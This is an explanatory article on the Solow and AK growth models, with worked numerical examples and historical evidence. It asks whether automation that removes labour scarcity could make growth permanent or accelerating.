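# The AK model of endogenous growth and whether AI could make economic growth accelerate without limit

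## Why growth from capital alone normally stops

In the AK model of economic growth, output is proportional to the stock of capital, so an economy can grow forever by saving and investing. Economists have mostly treated the model as a special case. In the standard theory, each addition to capital yields less than the one before, so growth from investment alone eventually stops. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the AK model because machines able to do everything that workers do would remove the scarcity of labor that makes returns to capital fall. Judging whether growth could then continue, speed up or become infinite requires knowing why it stops in the standard theory.

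That theory dates from 1956, when the American economist Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* described an economy that produces a single good with capital and labour. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published essentially the same model that year, as Solow noted half a century later in remarks quoted in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009). Economists call it the Solow model, the Solow–Swan model or the neoclassical growth model.

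### Output, capital and saving

Output, written Y, is everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP). Capital, written K, consists of produced goods that people use to make other goods, such as buildings, machines and computers. Output is a flow, measured per year, while capital is a stock that exists at a given moment.

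People consume part of each year's output and save the rest. In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out government and foreign trade, everything they save becomes investment, meaning new capital. The saving rate s is the share of output that goes this way. Meanwhile some of the existing capital wears out, and the depreciation rate δ is the share that does so each year. Over a year, then, capital changes by

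sY − δK

or new investment minus wear.

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate. If output rises from 100 to 140 over a few decades and then stays there, its level is permanently higher but its growth rate is back to zero. A higher growth rate compounds, so output grows about sevenfold in a century at 2 percent a year and about nineteenfold at 3 percent.

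### Diminishing returns

A production function states how much output a given amount of capital and labour yields. The most common one in growth theory is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

L is labour, counted in workers or hours. A is technology in a broad sense, and doubling it doubles what the same capital and labour produce. The capital exponent α lies between zero and one and is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent.

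Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, defend it by arguing that a second earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output. Solow acknowledged that the assumption amounts to supposing "that there is no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land".

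Increasing capital alone brings diminishing returns. With α at one third, doubling capital multiplies output by only 1.26, and doubling output takes eight times the capital. University lecture notes by Whelan (2021), *The Solow Model*, give the example of a firm with ten workers. The firm can use ten computers, and perhaps a few more for working from home or as spares, but beyond some point another computer hardly helps because nobody is free to use it.

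The exponent α also determines how income is divided between capital's owners and workers. Under competition, firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output. With the Cobb-Douglas function, capital's owners then receive the fraction α of all income and workers receive 1 − α, regardless of the quantities of capital and labor. These fractions are called factor shares. According to Trammell and Korinek, capital's share in rich countries has historically been about one third, so α is usually set to one third.

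### Where capital settles

Dividing the change in capital by K gives capital's growth rate, s(Y/K) − δ. This rate depends on Y/K, the average output per unit of capital, which falls as capital accumulates if technology and the workforce are fixed. Each unit of capital therefore generates less new investment but wears out at the same rate. Eventually, investment is only enough to replace the capital that wears out.

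For example, let A = 1, L = 1 and α = 1/3, so output is the cube root of capital. People save a fifth of output (s = 0.2), and a twentieth of the capital stock wears out each year (δ = 0.05).

| Capital | Output | Investment | Depreciation | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.252 | 0.100 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 2.9% |
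| 8 | 2.00 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.29 | 0.458 | 0.600 | −1.2% |

Capital settles where 0.2K^(1/3) = 0.05K. That requires K^(2/3) = 4, so K = 8 and output is 2. An economy that starts with less capital grows towards this point, and one that starts with more shrinks to it. At that point, people still save a fifth of their income every year, but all of it goes to replacing worn-out capital.

Now suppose they double the saving rate to 0.4. Investment jumps to 0.8 while depreciation is still 0.4, so capital at first grows by 5 percent a year and output by about 1.7 percent. As before, growth slows and eventually stops, this time with capital at about 22.6 and output at about 2.83, 41 percent above its earlier level. Even if people saved everything, output would never exceed about 4.5. If the workforce grows, total output keeps pace with the number of workers, but output per worker still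 levels off.

The adjustment is slow. With these numbers, an economy near its resting point closes about 3.3 percent of the remaining gap each year, so it takes about 21 years to close half of it. A country that has raised its saving rate can therefore seem for decades to have permanently raised its growth rate.

Solow was responding to the earlier growth theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which output per unit of capital was constant and a poor country with idle labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In his 1987 Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow recalled that this recipe had "sounded implausible" to him. In his own model, higher saving speeds up growth only temporarily, while output moves to a higher level.

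History offers some support. Whelan notes that Germany and Japan grew very strongly after the Second World War had destroyed much of their capital, as economies far below their resting point should. He also cites Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, who found that by 2002 the regions of Vietnam hit hardest by American bombing showed little lasting damage relative to other regions. The Soviet Union is the usual example of growth through accumulation. Economists who studied its rapid post-war expansion found that it came from more capital and labour, while efficiency improved more slowly than in the West, if at all. The Soviet figures were hard to piece together, and a planned economy can slow down for many reasons, so the case is consistent with Solow's account but doesn't prove it.

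### Technology keeps growth going

Output per worker in rich countries has nevertheless kept rising for well over a century. In the Solow model, only improving technology, a rising A, can explain this. Each improvement raises output per unit of capital, offsetting the decline that capital accumulation causes, so investment continues to exceed what is needed to replace worn-out capital.

If A grows at a rate g and the workforce at a rate n, output grows at g plus α times the growth of capital plus (1 − α)n. On a steady path capital grows exactly as fast as output. Putting one growth rate in for both and solving gives growth in output per worker of

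g / (1 − α)

When α is one third, technology that improves by 1 percent a year raises output per worker by 1.5 percent a year. One percentage point comes directly from the technology, and the remaining half point comes from the extra capital that people build with their higher incomes.

Statisticians estimate A as total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined index of capital and labour. In American private business outside farming, output per hour grew by 2.0 percent a year between 1987 and 2025 and total factor productivity by 0.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The rest of the growth in output per hour came from more capital per hour of work and a more skilled and experienced workforce. Total factor productivity is a residual, so it also includes the effects of economies of scale and the movement of resources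 between firms. Whelan warns that the split can overstate capital's contribution, since much of the new capital would not have been built without the technology that made it worthwhile.

Solow concluded that permanent growth in output per unit of labour "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense", as he put it in his Nobel lecture. But his model does not determine that rate, g, and the economist using the model simply picks a value for it. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, describe technology in the neoclassical model as an important force whose evolution the model leaves out. The model therefore explains how an economy responds to technical progress and why saving cannot replace it, but not where that progress comes from.

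### Kaldor's regularities

Even so, the Solow model matches the broad record of rich economies well. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed what he called stylized facts about growth. Output per worker and capital per worker both rise at steady rates. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to capital and labour show no long-run trend. A Solow economy with steady technical progress behaves this way, and economists still regard matching Kaldor's facts as the minimum requirement for a growth model.

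Kaldor presented no data of his own. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) checked his list against American and British figures since the Second World War and judged constant trends a reasonable first description. In the United States, the capital stock has stayed around 2.9 times annual GDP, and its gross return around 11 percent. But growth in American GDP per worker fell from 2.7 percent a year in 1947–67 to 1.1 percent in 2007–17, and labour's share of American income has declined since 1990. Britain's labour share fell in the 1970s and 1980s, then recovered to about two thirds. Full automation could bring much larger departures from Kaldor's list. In their revised survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that machines able to carry out all of production would break his regularities altogether.

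### How easily capital replaces labour

The Cobb-Douglas function implies constant income shares because it fixes how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, ε is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of that input relative to the other.

Left and right shoes are perfect complements. However cheap left shoes become, nobody wants more of them than of right shoes, so ε is zero. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes. When factory goods became cheap and plentiful, people switched to them so readily that the share of income spent on them rose, which happens whenever ε is above one. Economists call inputs gross substitutes if their elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly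 one.

If capital per worker keeps rising while technology stays fixed and ε is below one, output per worker approaches a ceiling and capital's share of income shrinks towards zero. Lasting growth with steady shares then requires labour-augmenting technological progress, which has the same effect on output as adding workers. Trammell and Korinek report that most estimates put ε between capital and labour well below one, so the historical evidence is, if anything, less favourable to growth through capital alone than the worked example above.

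If ε is above one, growth need not stop. Solow worked through such a case in 1956, using the production function Y = (a√K + √L)², where a is a constant and ε equals two. Output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a². With a fixed workforce and the saving and depreciation rates of the worked example, investment exceeds depreciation at every level of capital if a² is above 0.25. Capital and output per worker then rise without limit, even though technology never improves.

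## How the AK model produces permanent growth

In Solow's example with an elasticity of two, output per unit of capital keeps falling as capital accumulates, but it never drops below a floor. The AK model removes the fall altogether:

Y = AK

In the AK model, A is a fixed number, the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. The model is the Cobb-Douglas function with a capital exponent α of exactly one and a labour exponent of zero. A firm with ten workers would gain as much from its hundredth computer as from its first. Economists have proposed several reasons why returns to capital might not diminish, for instance that firms learn from one another's investments, but the arithmetic of growth is the same whichever is right.

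### The growth equation

As in the Solow model, capital changes by sY − δK over a year. Putting AK in place of Y gives sAK − δK, and dividing by K gives capital's growth rate:

growth = sA − δ

Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at this rate too. Solow's version of the equation has Y/K in place of A, and Y/K falls as capital accumulates. In the AK model, every term on the right-hand side stays constant as the economy gets richer.

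Let A = 0.35, so that capital is worth a little under three years' output, as it is in the United States. People again save a fifth of output, and a twentieth of the capital wears out each year. Then 100 units of capital produce 35 units of output, and people invest 7 of them. Of those 7, 5 replace worn-out capital and 2 add to the stock. The following year, 102 units of capital produce 35.7 units of output, and capital and output both keep growing at 2 percent a year forever.

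If people raise the saving rate to 0.3, they invest 10.5 of the initial 35 units of output, and the economy grows 5.5 percent a year forever. In the Solow economy of the earlier worked example, the same change would eventually raise output by 22 percent, and growth would then return to zero. In the AK economy, output after a century is roughly thirty times what it would have been at the old saving rate. Consumption drops by an eighth at first, because people consume 70 percent of output instead of 80, but it overtakes its old path in less than four years.

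The Harrod–Domar theory has the same growth formula, and Solow found its recipe for growth implausible. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he remarked that if development were that easy, it would be hard to understand why more poor countries had not taken the same route, and rich countries would surely want to take it sometimes too.

The Harrod–Domar theory and the AK model differ in what they assume about workers. In the Harrod–Domar theory, each unit of output needs a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour, so output is the smaller of AK and BL, where B is the output one worker can produce with enough equipment. The formula sA − δ applies only while there are idle workers to use new machines. Aghion and Howitt (2008) point out in *The AK Model* that growth in output per person cannot last in the Harrod–Domar theory, because it requires capital per worker to rise, which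 eventually makes labour the scarce input. From then on, output grows only as fast as the workforce. The AK model has no such limit, so the formula holds however much capital there is per worker.

Growth in the plain AK model is permanent, but its rate is constant. Output rises by a larger amount each year but by the same percentage. Saving a larger share of output raises that percentage once, and only up to a limit, because people cannot invest more than they produce. If they invest everything (s = 1), output grows at A − δ, or 30 percent a year in the example. For growth to accelerate without end, either A would have to keep rising or the exponent on capital would have to be above one.

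The formula also allows permanent decline. When people save less than δ/A, which is one seventh here, investment does not cover wear and the economy shrinks at a constant rate. Nothing in the equation makes growth more likely than decline, as Rebelo (1990) observed of his own version in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*. If the population is growing, output per person rises more slowly than total output. With 1 percent more people each year, output per person in the economy that grows by 2 percent rises by about 1 percent.

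### When households choose how much to save

So far the saving rate has been a number that the economist picks. Rebelo, whose paper became the standard reference for the AK model, instead let households choose how much to consume at each date, with the aim of making their lifetime utility as large as possible. Utility here is a numerical measure of how much they value their consumption. A household that consumes C at time t, counted in years from today, gets utility at the rate

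e^(−ρt) C^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

and its lifetime utility is the total of this over all future dates. (When θ is one, the logarithm of C takes the place of the fraction.)

The first parameter, ρ, measures impatience. With ρ = 0.02, the household gives utility next year about 2 percent less weight than utility today. The second, θ, measures aversion to uneven consumption. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more unit of it falls by θ percent. A household with a high θ that expects to be much richer later has little reason to save, because saving would move consumption to a time when it will already have plenty.

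Suppose the household gives up one unit of consumption and invests it for a year. By then the unit has produced A and lost δ through wear, so the net return is A − δ. Against this return the household sets two costs of waiting. Impatience costs ρ. The other cost arises because consumption is growing, at some rate g, which lowers the value of an extra unit by θg over the year. Households adjust their saving until the return just equals the sum of the costs, A − δ = ρ + θg, and so consumption grows at

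g = (A − δ − ρ) / θ

Capital and output grow at the same rate g, which requires a saving rate of (g + δ)/A. More patient households save more, so their economy grows faster. If households' discount rate ρ is greater than the net return on capital, A − δ, they run capital down and the economy shrinks.

However, the model gives strange results. With A = 0.35 and δ = 0.05, the return is 30 percent a year. If ρ = 0.02 and θ = 2, both within the range economists commonly use, households save 54 percent of their income because the return is so high, and the economy grows by 14 percent a year. Lowering growth to 2 percent with the same ρ requires θ = 14, which represents an extreme dislike of uneven consumption.

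There is also a restriction on the parameters. Along the growth path, undiscounted utility changes at the rate (1 − θ)g. If θ is below one and this rate is at least as high as ρ, utility grows as fast as impatience discounts it, and lifetime utility is infinite. Many different plans would then all be infinitely good, and the household would have no basis for choosing between them. To rule this out, Rebelo required, in the one-sector case,

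ρ > (1 − θ)(A − δ)

Any household with some impatience and a θ of one or more meets this condition. With a θ of 0.5 and a 30 percent return, ρ would have to exceed 0.15. The condition is equivalent to g being less than A − δ, the growth rate of an economy that invests everything, so it also ensures that households consume something.

### What capital and labour earn

The 30 percent return follows from taking Y = AK literally. Each unit of capital adds A to output, so if firms pay capital's owners what it adds, the owners receive AK, which is all of output. An extra worker adds nothing to output, so workers earn nothing. If the capital stock is worth three years' output, A is one third, and after 5 percent depreciation the owners earn a return of about 28 percent a year.

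Actual returns on capital are far lower than the literal model implies, because most income goes to workers. The gross return that Herrendorf and colleagues found for American capital is about a third of the model's.

Rebelo avoided the problem by defining capital more broadly, to include both physical capital and human capital, the skills people acquire through education and training. Part of what the national accounts record as wages is therefore a return on capital. This definition makes the capital stock larger and the return on each unit smaller. If people's skills were worth another six years' output and wore out as fast as machines, A would be one ninth and the net return about 6 percent. But growth of 2 percent would then require people to invest 63 percent of output, including everything they put into acquiring skills.

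He also acknowledged that economists usually dismissed the simple linear model because labour seems to play no role in it and land plays none. To answer them, he divided the economy into two sectors. One makes capital goods using only capital, with constant returns. The other makes consumption goods using capital and a fixed supply of land and other inputs that nobody can produce. Capital still grows at a constant rate, and so does consumption, though more slowly. For example, if the capital exponent in the consumption sector is one half and capital grows at 4 percent a year, consumption grows at 2 percent, and capital goods become 2 percent cheaper each year relative to consumption goods. A country with more land consumes more but grows no faster.

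Growth can be permanent even if only part of the economy has constant returns to capital. Rebelo's condition is that people can produce a "core" of capital goods without using fixed inputs, either directly or to make other inputs. If the core includes several kinds of capital, such as machines and skills, each kind can have diminishing returns on its own, as long as doubling all of them doubles the output of core capital goods.

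### Catching up, taxes and shocks

Since the growth rate does not depend on K, an AK economy has no resting point to approach and no period of adjustment. A country that starts with half as much capital per person as another, and is otherwise identical, grows at the same percentage rate and stays half as rich forever. Aghion and Howitt contrast this with the Solow model, where two such countries end up with the same income because the poorer one grows faster. If the saving rates differ even slightly, the ratio of the two countries' incomes grows without limit. (Rebelo's version with separate stocks of machines and skills does have an adjustment period, during which the two grow at different rates until they reach the right proportion.)

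A temporary disturbance has a permanent effect for the same reason. Suppose a war destroys a tenth of the capital. A Solow economy would gradually make up the loss. An AK economy would immediately resume growing at 2 percent, but its output would remain a tenth below the path it would have followed. Five years of saving 30 percent of output instead of 20 would likewise leave output about 19 percent higher at every later date. Paul Romer, whose 1986 article helped to revive growth theory, noted that in the standard model neither current disturbances nor initial conditions affect output in the long run. The recovery of the bombed Vietnamese regions fits that model better than AK.

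Rebelo focused mainly on taxes. He wanted to explain why some countries, such as Japan and Brazil, had grown fast since the Second World War while others had seen no significant change in living standards. In the Solow model, a tax that discourages investment slows growth only temporarily, and he considered this effect too weak to explain such large differences.

In the AK model, an income tax permanently lowers growth. If the government takes a tenth of all income and invests none of it, and households keep saving a fifth of the rest, investment falls from 7 percent of the capital stock to 6.3 percent, and growth falls from 2 percent a year to 1.3 percent. In the Solow model, the same tax would eventually make output about 5 percent lower, with no lasting effect on growth. The AK result is similar when households choose how much to save, because a tax on income or investment reduces their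 return from postponing consumption.

A constant tax on consumption, by contrast, reduces consumption but doesn't affect growth. It raises the price of consumption today and in the future by the same proportion, so postponing consumption is as attractive as before.

Rebelo assumed that the government spends the tax revenue on things that affect neither production nor the value people place on extra private consumption. If it built useful roads with the money, growth would fall by less, or might not fall at all. The effect also depends on which kinds of capital the tax reaches. When machines and skills are separate and the tax does not fall on the production of skills, people shift towards skills, and growth falls by less. In a model by the American economist Robert Lucas, which also has constant returns to capital, people produce skills without any physical capital, and there an income tax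 of this kind has no effect on long-run growth.

### An exponent of exactly one

All of these results depend on α being equal to one. To see by how much, keep the workforce fixed and let output be AK^α. The growth rate of capital becomes

sAK^(α−1) − δ

As K rises, growth slows if α is below one, stopping at K = (sA/δ)^(1/(1−α)), and speeds up if α is above one. Aghion and Howitt call the case where α equals one a knife-edge, the usual term in growth theory for a result that disappears when a parameter moves slightly in either direction.

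How long the difference takes to show can be found by defining x = K^(1−α). Its rate of change is

dx/dt = (1 − α)(sA − δx)

Let capital start at K = 1, so that x also starts at 1, and keep s = 0.2, A = 0.35 and δ = 0.05. Then sA = 0.07, sA/δ = 1.4, and the solution is

x = 1.4 − 0.4e^(−0.05(1−α)t)

while capital grows at 0.07/x − 0.05. Whatever the value of α, this growth rate starts at 2 percent a year.

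With α = 0.95, growth halves to 1 percent when x reaches 0.07/0.06, or 1.167. This happens when e^(−0.0025t) = 0.583, after about 216 years. Growth stops when x reaches 1.4, where K = 1.4^20, or about 837.

With α = 1.05, x equals K^(−0.05), so capital becomes infinite when x falls to zero. The solution is now x = 1.4 − 0.4e^(0.0025t), which reaches zero when e^(0.0025t) = 3.5, after about 501 years.

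| Years from start | Capital growth, α = 0.95 | Capital growth, α = 1 | Capital growth, α = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 400 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 17.4% |

The three economies still look similar after thirty years, with outputs of 1.72, 1.82 and 1.94 times the starting level. After four centuries, the first has almost stopped growing, and the third is about a hundred years from infinite output.

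Solow made a similar calculation in 1994 to show that the AK model fails if returns to capital are even slightly increasing, just as it does if they are slightly diminishing. He also used an exponent of 1.05, with net investment at a tenth of output and capital worth one year's output, and found that a country like Germany or France would reach infinite output in about 200 years. His estimate is shorter than the 501 years above mainly because his figures imply that capital initially grows by 10 percent a year. With capital worth three years' output, his formula gives 600 years.

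Solow's argument depends little on the exact date. Supposing that the explosion is a million years off would not save the model, because with his figures the exponent would then have to be about 1.00001, which nobody could tell apart from one. He thought that even 1.05 might be impossible to detect in data. He wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect returns to be exactly constant.

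Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, replied that the exponent need not equal one throughout. They were writing about research, where growth can continue if adding to an already large stock of knowledge still yields some new ideas. They took the reasoning from earlier work on capital. Suppose output is 0.35K + K^(1/3), where K is capital and the workforce is fixed. Returns to capital diminish at every level, yet output per unit of capital never falls below 0.35. With the same saving and depreciation rates, capital grows by 2.9 percent a year when K is 100 and by 2.2 percent when K is 1,000, and its growth rate falls toward 2 percent but never below it. Solow's 1956 example in which the elasticity of substitution is two behaves in the same way.

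This reply weakens the objection, because a small change in the floor alters the growth rate slightly and does not end growth. But it still depends on a floor high enough to cover depreciation. Dalgaard and Kreiner allowed that it might be reasonable to assume that returns to physical capital fall to zero if labour and land are fixed, but they found the same assumption much less intuitive for knowledge.

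Another defence is that rival theories have the same weakness. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, proved that any model built to deliver steady exponential growth must contain at least one knife-edge condition, meaning one that an arbitrarily small change would break. The AK model places this condition on capital, while other theories place it on knowledge or population. The growth economist Charles Jones preferred population, arguing that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow doubted this, since birth rates can depend on population size. Economists therefore cannot reject the AK model merely for having a knife-edge condition. They have to ask whether constant returns to capital are more or less plausible than the conditions other theories require. Data cannot establish that an exponent is exactly one, because, as Growiec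 also noted, no statistical test will reject a sufficiently small deviation.

For many purposes, α does not need to be exactly 1. In *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, Temple (2003) argues that growth theorists' traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided and leads them to pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. The economy with α = 0.95 illustrates his point. It eventually stops growing, but by then its output is almost 600 times the starting level.

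A claim about growth over the coming decades therefore requires only that α be close to one. In the worked example above, capital's growth rate takes about 10.8/(1 − α) years to halve, which is 16 years with the conventional α of one third, 36 years with 0.7 and 108 years with 0.9. For growth to last forever, returns to capital must stay exactly constant or settle at a high enough floor. If α exceeds one, the predicted date of infinite output is sensitive to the size of the excess. The date is five centuries away when α is 1.05 and twenty-five centuries away when it is 1.01.

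## Whether constant returns to capital fit the historical record

Capital's share of income has historically been about a third, so economists who thought the capital exponent α might be close to one had to explain why that share was a poor guide to α. Some assumed labour was not scarce. Others argued that investment benefits people who do not pay for it, or that part of what the accounts record as wages is really a return on capital.

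### Economies without scarce labour

The mathematician John von Neumann described an endlessly expanding economy in the 1930s. In his model, people make every good from other goods, with constant returns to scale. Workers enter only through the necessities they consume, and he assumed labour and natural resources were unlimited. Everything beyond the necessities goes back into production. In the simplest case, if 100 tonnes of grain, used as seed and as food for farm workers, yield 105 tonnes a year later, the economy can grow by 5 percent a year forever.

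Harrod and Domar obtained the same kind of growth by assuming that some workers were idle. That assumption suited the 1930s, when unemployment was high, but not the rich economies after the Second World War, where most people who wanted a job had one.

### Knowledge that spills over from investment

In 1962 the American economist Marvin Frankel derived the Harrod–Domar growth rate in a model with full employment. Aghion and Howitt credit him with the first AK model that could explain lasting growth in output per person. *Economies of Scale and Constant Returns to Capital* (2000), a note in the *American Economic Review*, asked why Frankel's article had stayed obscure when it anticipated so much of the modern literature.

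Frankel's argument was that firms learn by investing and cannot keep what they learn to themselves. Workers change jobs, suppliers serve several customers, and competitors copy. Suppose there are N identical firms with one worker each, and a firm with capital k produces

y = P k^α

Here P is productivity, which is the same for all firms and depends on the capital K that they own between them:

P = cK^η

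The number c is a constant. The exponent η measures the spillover, as the percentage by which every firm's productivity rises when total capital rises by 1 percent. Each firm owns K/N, so total output is

Y = N × cK^η × (K/N)^α = cN^(1−α) K^(α+η)

If α + η is below one, growth stops, as in the Solow model without technical progress. If it is above one, growth accelerates. If it is exactly one, output is AK, where A = cN^(1−α).

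Suppose there are 100 firms, α is one third, and η is two thirds. If one firm alone doubles its capital, its output rises by only 27 percent, and 26 percentage points of that come from its own machines. If all 100 firms double their capital, the machines again multiply each firm's output by 1.26, and the added knowledge multiplies it by another 1.59, so output doubles. The economy as a whole therefore has constant returns to capital even though each firm faces diminishing returns.

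Private investment is then too low. A small firm treats P as given, because its own machines hardly change the total. It expects another unit of capital to add αA to its output, but the gain to the whole economy is A. With A at 0.35, the firm's gross return is 11.7 percent and the economy's is 35 percent. Households with the same preferences as before (ρ = 0.02 and θ = 2) save 21 percent of output instead of 54, and the economy grows by 2.3 percent a year instead of 14.

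In theory, a government could close the gap by paying two thirds of the cost of new capital and funding this with a constant tax on consumption. Firms could not close it by agreement because, as Romer (1986) pointed out in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, each firm would gain by not investing its share, and new firms could use the knowledge without having joined.

Spillovers also remove an odd feature of the literal AK model, in which workers earn nothing. In the example, workers receive two thirds of income, and the gross return on capital is close to the 11 percent that Herrendorf and colleagues found in American data. But the spillover has to be very large, with two thirds of the gain from an average investment going to people other than the investor.

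The model also predicts that larger economies grow faster, but large countries have not consistently outgrown small ones. Because A equals cN^(1−α), a country with twice as many firms and workers has an A that is 59 percent higher, so it should grow much faster. A growing workforce should also make growth accelerate. Making productivity depend on the average firm's capital instead of the total removes this effect of size, but then it is hard to see why shared knowledge should become less useful as the number of firms rises.

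In Romer's model, firms accumulate knowledge, and production has increasing rather than constant returns to that knowledge. Growth can speed up, but only to a limit, because doubling research resources less than doubles the new knowledge they yield. The AK model is a special case that later economists took from his work.

Paul Romer had some evidence that growth had accelerated. He looked at output per hour in whichever country was the world's most productive at the time. It did not grow in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785, but it grew by 1.4 percent a year in Britain between 1820 and 1890 and by 2.3 percent a year in the United States between 1890 and 1979. Growth in output per person also tended to rise from decade to decade in all 11 countries with long records, and the trend was significant at the 10 percent level in eight of them. But the American trend was not significant when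 he started the data in 1870. Much of the acceleration in his data came from the start of industrial growth.

### Skills as capital, and a floor under returns

In 1988, Robert Lucas looked for constant returns in education. In his model, an hour of study raises a person's skills by the same percentage however much that person already knows. Skills can therefore grow at a constant rate forever, and a more skilled workforce has the same effect on output as a larger one. Because skills are lost when people die, Lucas also had to assume that each generation starts from what the previous one knew.

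Rebelo's broad capital, which combines machines and skills, also reduces to AK, as Jones (1995) showed in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. Let output be Ak^α h^(1−α), where k is machines and h is skills. Either one alone has diminishing returns, but people who can invest in both will keep them in the most productive proportion, which is h/k = (1−α)/α if they wear out equally fast. If α is one third, h always equals 2k, and substituting 2k for h makes output proportional to k. Growth should therefore rise and fall with investment in machines, a prediction that can be tested without measuring skills.

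Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli showed in 1990 that growth can continue without constant returns to capital, provided returns stay above a high enough floor. One example is an economy in which output is 0.35K + K^(1/3), where K is capital. In this model, a poor country partly catches up with a richer one. With a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, a country that starts with an eighth of another's capital eventually has about 70 percent as much and gets no closer.

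The division of income is harder to reconcile with history. If workers contribute only to the second term and receive two thirds of it, they earn 49 percent of income when K is 1, 28 percent when K is 8 and less than 2 percent when K is 1,000. In rich countries, labour continued to receive most of income while capital per worker grew many times over.

### Whether poor countries catch up

One way to test these ideas is to estimate α from how much output rises with capital. According to Aghion and Howitt, Romer did this in 1987 and got an estimate between 0.7 and 1.0, which seemed to support large spillovers. But this method can overstate α. In a Solow economy on its steady path, capital and output grow at the same rate because technology is improving, so capital appears to have an exponent of one even if the true exponent is a third.

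The Solow model predicts that poor countries will catch up with rich ones that are otherwise identical, and the AK model does not. Economists therefore asked whether poor countries do catch up. Romer (1994) recalled that new data sets covering many countries over long periods made this the most prominent question in the field. William Baumol, an early user of the data, found in 1986 that poorer countries such as Japan and Italy had closed much of their gap with the United States.

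Whether countries' incomes appeared to converge depended heavily on which countries were compared. In 1986 Romer cited work by Erich Streissler, who measured the spread of incomes in each year from 1950 to 1974. The spread clearly narrowed among countries that were rich by 1974, but not among countries that had already been fairly well off in 1950. The group chosen by its 1974 income included Japan but left out Argentina, Chile and Venezuela, which had fallen behind. Picking countries that ended up rich almost guarantees that the poorer ones will appear to have caught up.

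The Solow model predicts conditional convergence, meaning that a country grows faster the further it is below its own resting point. A country that saves little has a lower resting point, so the model does not predict that every poor country will catch up. In 1992 Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil tested this on data for 1960–85, with 98 countries in their largest sample. After allowing for differences in investment and population growth, they found that countries did converge, but slowly.

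Slow convergence implies a high exponent on capital. With an exponent of one third, the Solow economy of the worked example closes 3.3 percent of the remaining gap each year. It would close 1.7 percent with an exponent of two thirds, and none with an exponent of one. Mankiw and his co-authors estimated the yearly rate at about 0.6 to 1.7 percent, depending on the group of countries, when they controlled only for investment and population growth, and at about 1.4 to 2 percent when they also controlled for schooling. According to Aghion and Howitt, an exponent of 0.7 to 0.8 is consistent with the observed speed.

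To explain such a high figure, Mankiw, Romer and Weil added skills to the Solow model, using secondary-school enrolment as a rough measure of investment in them. They found exponents of about one third on machines and one third on skills. The sum, two thirds, is far above the conventional α but well below the value of 1 that Rebelo's theory requires. With skills in the model, a 10 percent rise in the investment rate eventually raises output per worker by about 10 percent, compared with 5 percent without them.

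In 1994, Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel found that the countries where education expanded most between 1965 and 1985 had not grown correspondingly faster, while countries that started out with more education had grown faster. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Mankiw's group, and equally hard to reconcile with an AK model in which skills are part of capital. It suggests that education matters partly because it helps people adopt or invent technology.

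Convergence is a weaker test of returns to capital because poor countries may catch up by copying foreign methods. Daron Acemoglu and Jaume Ventura proposed that trade could also produce convergence. In their model, each country has constant returns to capital, but a country that grows faster than the others exports more, which lowers the price of its exports. Imported inputs then become more expensive, and its growth slows to the world rate. Aghion and Howitt call the argument instructive but reject it because growth does not worsen a country's terms of trade in this way. They conclude that the evidence as a whole favours diminishing returns.

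### Whether more investment brings lasting growth

Charles Jones tested the AK model within countries over time. In the AK economy with A at 0.35, an extra percentage point of output invested raises growth by 0.35 points forever. His sample was 15 rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) between 1950 and 1988. The figures for five of them, in percent of GDP, show how much investment changed:

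| Country | All investment, 1950–54 | All investment, 1985–88 | Equipment, 1950–54 | Equipment, 1985–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18.4 | 23.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Germany | 26.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Japan | 16.1 | 29.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| United Kingdom | 12.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| United States | 16.5 | 18.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

By the formula, growth should have risen by 4.7 percentage points in Japan and 2.3 in the United Kingdom. But British growth showed no trend, and Japanese growth fell by an average of 0.18 points a year, partly because the country had finished recovering from the war. Schooling could not have offset the effect of the extra investment, since it was rising too. The average American aged 25 or over had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986.

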